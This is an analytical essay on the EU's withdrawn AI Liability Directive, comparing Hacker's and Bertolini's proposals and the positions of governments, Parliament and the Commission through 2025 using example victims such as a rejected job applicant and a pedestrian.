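The rejected job applicant would benefit more from these changes than the pedestrian. He has almost no evidence, but under Hacker's version he could obtain the recruitment system's records by showing that he had suffered harm and the employer had used AI. If the records showed that nobody had supervised the system properly, the court would presume that this failure had led to his rejection. The employer could still try to show that the applicant would have been rejected anyway.

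The Commission excluded cases in which a recruiter had looked at the score before deciding, and this might remain an obstacle. In his earlier paper, Hacker wanted to delete the passage that excludes them. He had good reason, because inadequate human oversight matters most when a human is supposed to check the result.

The applicant would also need someone to interpret the records. Hacker had observed in the same paper that errors are easy to spot when face recognition confuses two people. But there is no "true" score for the future performance of someone who was never hired, so showing that a score was wrong may require an expensive expert. He therefore recommended help with litigation funding. His earlier plan would have made the claim even easier, because the court would have presumed fault from the start and the employer would have had to disclose its training data and fairness tests to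 rebut that presumption.

### From AI to all software

Hacker's final recommendation took two steps: extend the law from AI to software in general, and replace the directive with a regulation.

Hacker gave several reasons for covering all software. The revised Product Liability Directive already does so, and the two laws were supposed to work together. Ordinary software can also be complex enough to make fault and causation difficult to prove. Finally, a law limited to AI invites disputes about what counts as AI. As an alternative, he proposed keeping the AI Act's definition and adding guidelines on where AI ends and traditional software begins.

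The recruitment example shows the appeal of the wider law. The employer could replace its AI system with a fixed formula, written by a programmer, that deducts points for certain postcodes. The formula might disadvantage the same ethnic group, and the applicant would know no more about why he was rejected. An AI liability law would not help him, but a software liability law could give him access to the formula.

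Hacker proposed applying the disclosure rules to all software. For software without AI, he proposed a presumption of causality only where the court found it "excessively difficult" for the victim to prove the causal link. MediaLaws objected that courts would have no standard for judging this difficulty. Under the Commission's proposal, courts were to judge it by features such as autonomy and opacity, which ordinary software mostly lacks.

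The objection is fair but not decisive, because the revised Product Liability Directive contains a similar test for all products, which courts will have to apply to ordinary software anyway. The 2022 draft of that law listed factors relevant to the test, such as how complex the product, the data and the causal link are. In many cases an expert who has seen the code will be able to trace the error, so proof will no longer be excessively difficult and the presumption will not apply. Disclosure would therefore probably matter more than the presumption for ordinary software.

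A related objection from MediaLaws, which is harder to answer, is that developers of software other than high-risk AI would face a new liability law without knowing in advance how to comply. The AI Act lists the duties of developers of high-risk AI, but other developers have no comparable list. The Commission's estimates of costs and benefits covered only AI, so extending the law to all software would also have required new estimates.

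### From a directive to a regulation

Hacker argued for a regulation because different national versions of a directive would harm both AI developers and consumers, while uniform rules would make the law clearer and encourage innovation. He noted that the EU had recently moved from directives to regulations in product safety and market regulation, the areas closest to product liability. He also suggested turning the Product Liability Directive into a regulation, but the EU adopted the revised version as a directive a few weeks later.

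Linklaters called the idea "extremely far-reaching and controversial" because it would interfere deeply with national liability systems. Hacker himself acknowledged that it might break with some countries' legal traditions. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already asked for a stronger justification of EU action in this field when the Commission was proposing only a directive.

If a regulation covered only disclosure and presumptions, its wording would be the same across the EU, but national law would still define fault and decide which losses deserve compensation. The job applicant could obtain the same records in two countries and receive damages in only one. To remove that difference, the EU would have to define fault and damage itself, which is the kind of interference critics feared.

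Bertolini also favoured a regulation, but a narrower one, limited to strict liability for high-risk AI. It would exclude ordinary software, including the employer's postcode formula. Where it applied, it would replace more national law because it would not rely on national concepts of fault.

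## How governments, Parliament and the Commission responded to the 2024 assessment

Governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU. According to France, a majority of them had already expressed major reservations about continuing with the AI Liability Directive at a working-group meeting in May 2024, before Hacker's study appeared. On 26 September, a week after the study came out, Hungary, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, sent governments questions about the directive's disclosure rules and its presumption of causality. Fourteen governments sent comments, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

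### What the fourteen governments wrote

France asked not to resume negotiations. It argued that French courts could already order a party to produce evidence and presume a causal link, and that victims could also rely on the revised Product Liability Directive. Czech law already imposes liability without fault for some damage caused by vehicles, objects and business operations, and Czechia feared that the proposed fault-based rules for AI might overshadow these more generous rules.

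Even governments that supported the directive's aim disliked the text. The Netherlands gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering failed. The victim could use the directive's presumption only after proving that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the accident. The Dutch government concluded that these conditions would increase the burden of proof in the Netherlands.

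Governments particularly resisted disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit, which Hacker wanted to make easier. Finland said it "strongly opposes" the idea. Lithuania allows disclosure orders only after a claim has reached court, and considered this rule a protection against abuse. Italy feared more unfounded claims. Croatia's government was among the few to accept the presumption of causality as drafted, because Croatian law has a similar rule for dangerous objects and activities.

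Three governments referred to the 2024 study:

- Latvia wanted the Council to consider strict liability, particularly for prohibited AI systems, and cited the relevant pages.
- Denmark mentioned the proposed extension to software as a reason not to go beyond a rebuttable presumption. It wanted the directive to cover only high-risk AI.
- Czechia asked whether liability for discrimination was already strict, as it understood the study to suggest. If so, a directive limited to fault-based claims would not have covered the rejected job applicant's discrimination claim.

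Only Latvia used the study to support a recommendation. It is less clear whether France and Belgium drew on it. France asked whether the presumption should cover breaches of Article 55 of the AI Act, as Hacker had recommended, but did not cite him, and it could have noticed the gap by comparing the 2022 proposal with the final Act. Belgium raised the same problem as Hacker's study, that failures of oversight usually come after the AI's output, but it cited only his earlier article, on human decision-makers who "rubberstamp" an AI system's advice.

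Hungary's questions did not mention ordinary software or a switch to a regulation, so most governments' silence on those ideas is weak evidence of what they thought of them.

### A simpler presumption

Hungary responded to the comments by redrafting the presumption in the Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October. The new draft removed the distinction between high-risk and other AI systems, the references to specific duties in the AI Act, and most of the conditions. Once a victim had proved the defendant's fault, the court would presume that the fault had led to the AI system's output, but the victim would still have to prove that the output had caused the damage.

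The pedestrian hit by the delivery robot could have relied on this presumption whether or not the robot counted as high-risk. But, as with the Dutch vacuum cleaner, she might still have had to show that the AI had failed rather than the brakes.

Hacker had also criticised the directive's dependence on the AI Act's risk categories, but he proposed adding a wider category, whereas Hungary removed the categories from the presumption. Hungary attributed its changes to governments' complaints about complexity. Belgium had specifically questioned why victims of lower-risk systems should receive less protection, so the idea need not have come from Hacker.

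The simpler text did not persuade governments. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that, at a meeting on 11 November, a large share of them saw no added value in the directive. France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal in trying to have it dropped.

### Parliament divides over the directive

Voss, who was again leading the work in JURI, nevertheless planned to have the directive adopted by February 2026. On 28 January 2025, he spoke to Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO), which was preparing an opinion for JURI. His main argument for the directive was that companies and victims faced 27 different national liability laws. But according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he also said he would consider dropping the text if it could not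 create value for businesses, consumers or member states.

Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting IMCO's opinion, wanted to reject the AI Liability Directive and see how the revised Product Liability Directive worked first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said there was "no known case" that existing law would not cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the AI Liability Directive because it would extend consumers' rights.

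Hahn's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a shortage of court cases may mean that existing law works or that victims like the rejected applicant cannot find enough evidence to sue. The shortage does make it hard to tell which legal changes would help, which is why the Netherlands had suggested workshops based on concrete examples.

Euronews (2025) reported that the centre-right and conservative groups broadly favoured scrapping the plan, while the centre-left, left and greens wanted to continue. Within the centre-right European People's Party, however, Voss disagreed with Andreas Schwab, who wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and return to liability in two years.

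JURI held a hearing on the directive on 30 January 2025 that included a presentation of Hacker's study. In *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, Kroet (2025) summarised the study as pointing to problems if large language models such as ChatGPT fell outside the Product Liability Directive. That risk existed mainly under the 1985 directive. The gaps in the revised directive mostly concern which types of harm it covers and who can be sued.

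In its position paper *Updated key messages on AILD*, Insurance Europe, the insurance industry's European federation, disputed that these gaps justified a new law. It argued that national law usually covers such harm already, and that there was no proof such harm would be central to future AI claims. Hacker had shown that the gaps exist, but neither side had good data on how many people they would affect.

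### The Commission announces the withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, twelve days after the hearing, the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It left open whether it would make another proposal or choose a different approach. Kroet reported that the Commission also said the directive could remain under consideration if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the coming year.

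Governments' opposition makes the stated reason credible but does not explain the timing of the withdrawal. The Commission knew about the opposition in November, yet in December its representative told JURI that the Commission was eager for discussions to move quickly (Sasdelli, *Proposed liability rules aim to shape AI responsibilities*). Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January, was also interested in continuing. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) attributes the change of course to the new Commission's campaign to simplify regulation. It notes that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it.

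American pressure is another possible explanation. The US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised AI regulation at a summit in Paris on the day the work programme came out, though the speech itself can hardly have changed the programme. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone wrote that US opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the directive's prospects had been poor before the summit.

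The Commission's stated reason did not refer to Hacker's study. Denmark's comments suggest that the study might have made agreement less likely by raising the prospect of a much broader law, but France and others had opposed the directive before the study was published.

Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". IMCO's group coordinators voted on 18 February to keep working on the liability rules, but the full committee came out against the directive on 20 May, by 32 votes to 15 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The European Parliament's summary says IMCO considered the directive "premature and unnecessary" and called on JURI to propose rejecting it. The opinion did not bind JURI, but it showed that Voss would struggle to find a majority.

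Civil-society organisations had written to the Commission on 7 April in an *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), published by the digital-rights group CDT. They asked the Commission to start preparing new rules immediately and to include liability without fault. They argued that a consumer could not realistically prove that an insurer's AI system had discriminated against them. They also pointed out that the revised Product Liability Directive allows no claim against a bank, insurer or public body that uses another company's AI system. The letter does not cite Hacker, who had described similar gaps, and its demand for liability without fault went further than his main recommendations.

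### Would the directive have replaced 27 sets of rules?

Voss, Nannini and the letter's signatories all argued that withdrawal would leave companies facing 27 national regimes. That is true, but the directive would have left most of those regimes in place, including their definitions of fault and damage, and let countries keep rules more favourable to victims.

Frattone therefore concluded that companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, and that withdrawing the directive hurt victims more than businesses. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, the law professor Mindy Duffourc also criticised the directive for not addressing how to identify a person at fault when an opaque system causes harm, for example in medicine. She thought national courts could adapt existing law, and that harmonisation might work better if it grew out of their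 experience.

Duffourc's approach would avoid imposing unfamiliar rules on 27 legal systems, but it needs victims willing to bring difficult test cases. The concern about fragmentation is a much stronger argument for a regulation that defines liability itself than for the directive the Commission withdrew.

### Bertolini's alternative

Bertolini proposed such a regulation in his study for JURI, published on 24 July 2025. One of Parliament's policy departments, not EPRS, commissioned the study. He compared four options: withdrawing the directive, keeping it as it was, adding a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI, and replacing it with strict liability for high-risk AI. He ranked strict liability first and the fault-based rule second.

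Bertolini thought keeping the directive unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it. Both options would let national laws diverge, but an ineffective directive would also make it harder to pass a better law later. He pointed to national rules that were already appearing, including a German law on automated driving and a draft Italian law on AI. He also thought the directive's objective idea of fault, based on breaches of AI-specific duties, fitted badly with areas such as medical malpractice, where courts examine the individual's conduct.

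His design differs from Hacker's in most respects:

| | Hacker (2024) | Bertolini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-impact AI, with some rules for all software | High-risk AI |
| Basis of liability | Mainly fault, with strict liability as an option for prohibited systems | Strict liability |
| Who pays the victim | Liable companies jointly | A single operator, which can then seek recovery from others |
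| What the victim must usually prove | Damage and a breach of duty | Damage, and that the AI system caused it |
| Evidence | Early and extensive disclosure | Limited duty for both sides to cooperate |
| Damage covered | Largely left to national law | Any physical or virtual harm, including damage to the AI system itself |

Both designs are meant to spare victims from working out which company made the mistake. Under Hacker's joint liability, however, a victim must first establish that at least one of the companies is liable. Bertolini considered joint liability insufficient when the cause is unclear and wanted the law to name one party in advance.

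He defined that party using the definition of "operator" in Parliament's 2020 resolution, but he also suggested using the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer", roughly the developer and the professional user. Inside Privacy describes liability as falling on either or both, depending on their involvement. If the law does not settle which of them pays, the pedestrian may again have to argue about the roles of the manufacturer and the delivery company, which would remove much of the benefit of making a single operator liable.

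Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had increased manufacturers' investment in safety, and thought that safety legislation and reputation mattered more. On this view, the main purpose of liability should be to compensate victims cheaply and predictably, which the delivery company can do through insurance even if it cannot make the system safer. The argument is persuasive for products that regulators already inspect closely, but less so for decisions such as hiring, where mistakes are hard to see and may never damage anyone's reputation.

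The two designs would also help different people. Recruitment software is high-risk under the AI Act, so the rejected applicant could use Bertolini's regime without proving that the employer was careless. But if the regime covered any harm caused by the system, the other unsuccessful applicants might claim too. Hacker had opposed strict liability for such systems in his earlier work for this reason. Limiting claims to unlawful discrimination would prevent those extra claims, but the applicant would then need evidence of discrimination, and Bertolini's regime offers less disclosure than Hacker's.

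The pedestrian would benefit only if the delivery robot counted as high-risk. The company could then escape liability only in cases of force majeure or, possibly, if she had behaved recklessly. If the robot did not count as high-risk, she would be better off under Hacker's wider category, provided that it included delivery robots.

### Formal withdrawal and what remains

The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the decision, but Frattone had expected the court to uphold it unless the Commission's justification was inadequate. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) record that on 3 December JURI voted by 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend not suing.

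The margin overstates support for the withdrawal itself. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reported that centre-right opposition was decisive, but that progressive members dropped the challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

Victims now depend on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law by 9 December 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. For recruitment software, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. A delay affects fault claims under national law, because a victim cannot show that an employer breached a duty that does not yet apply. The delay would have weakened Hacker's presumptions for high-risk systems in the same way. His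 presumption for the most capable general-purpose models would have been less affected, because the duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025.
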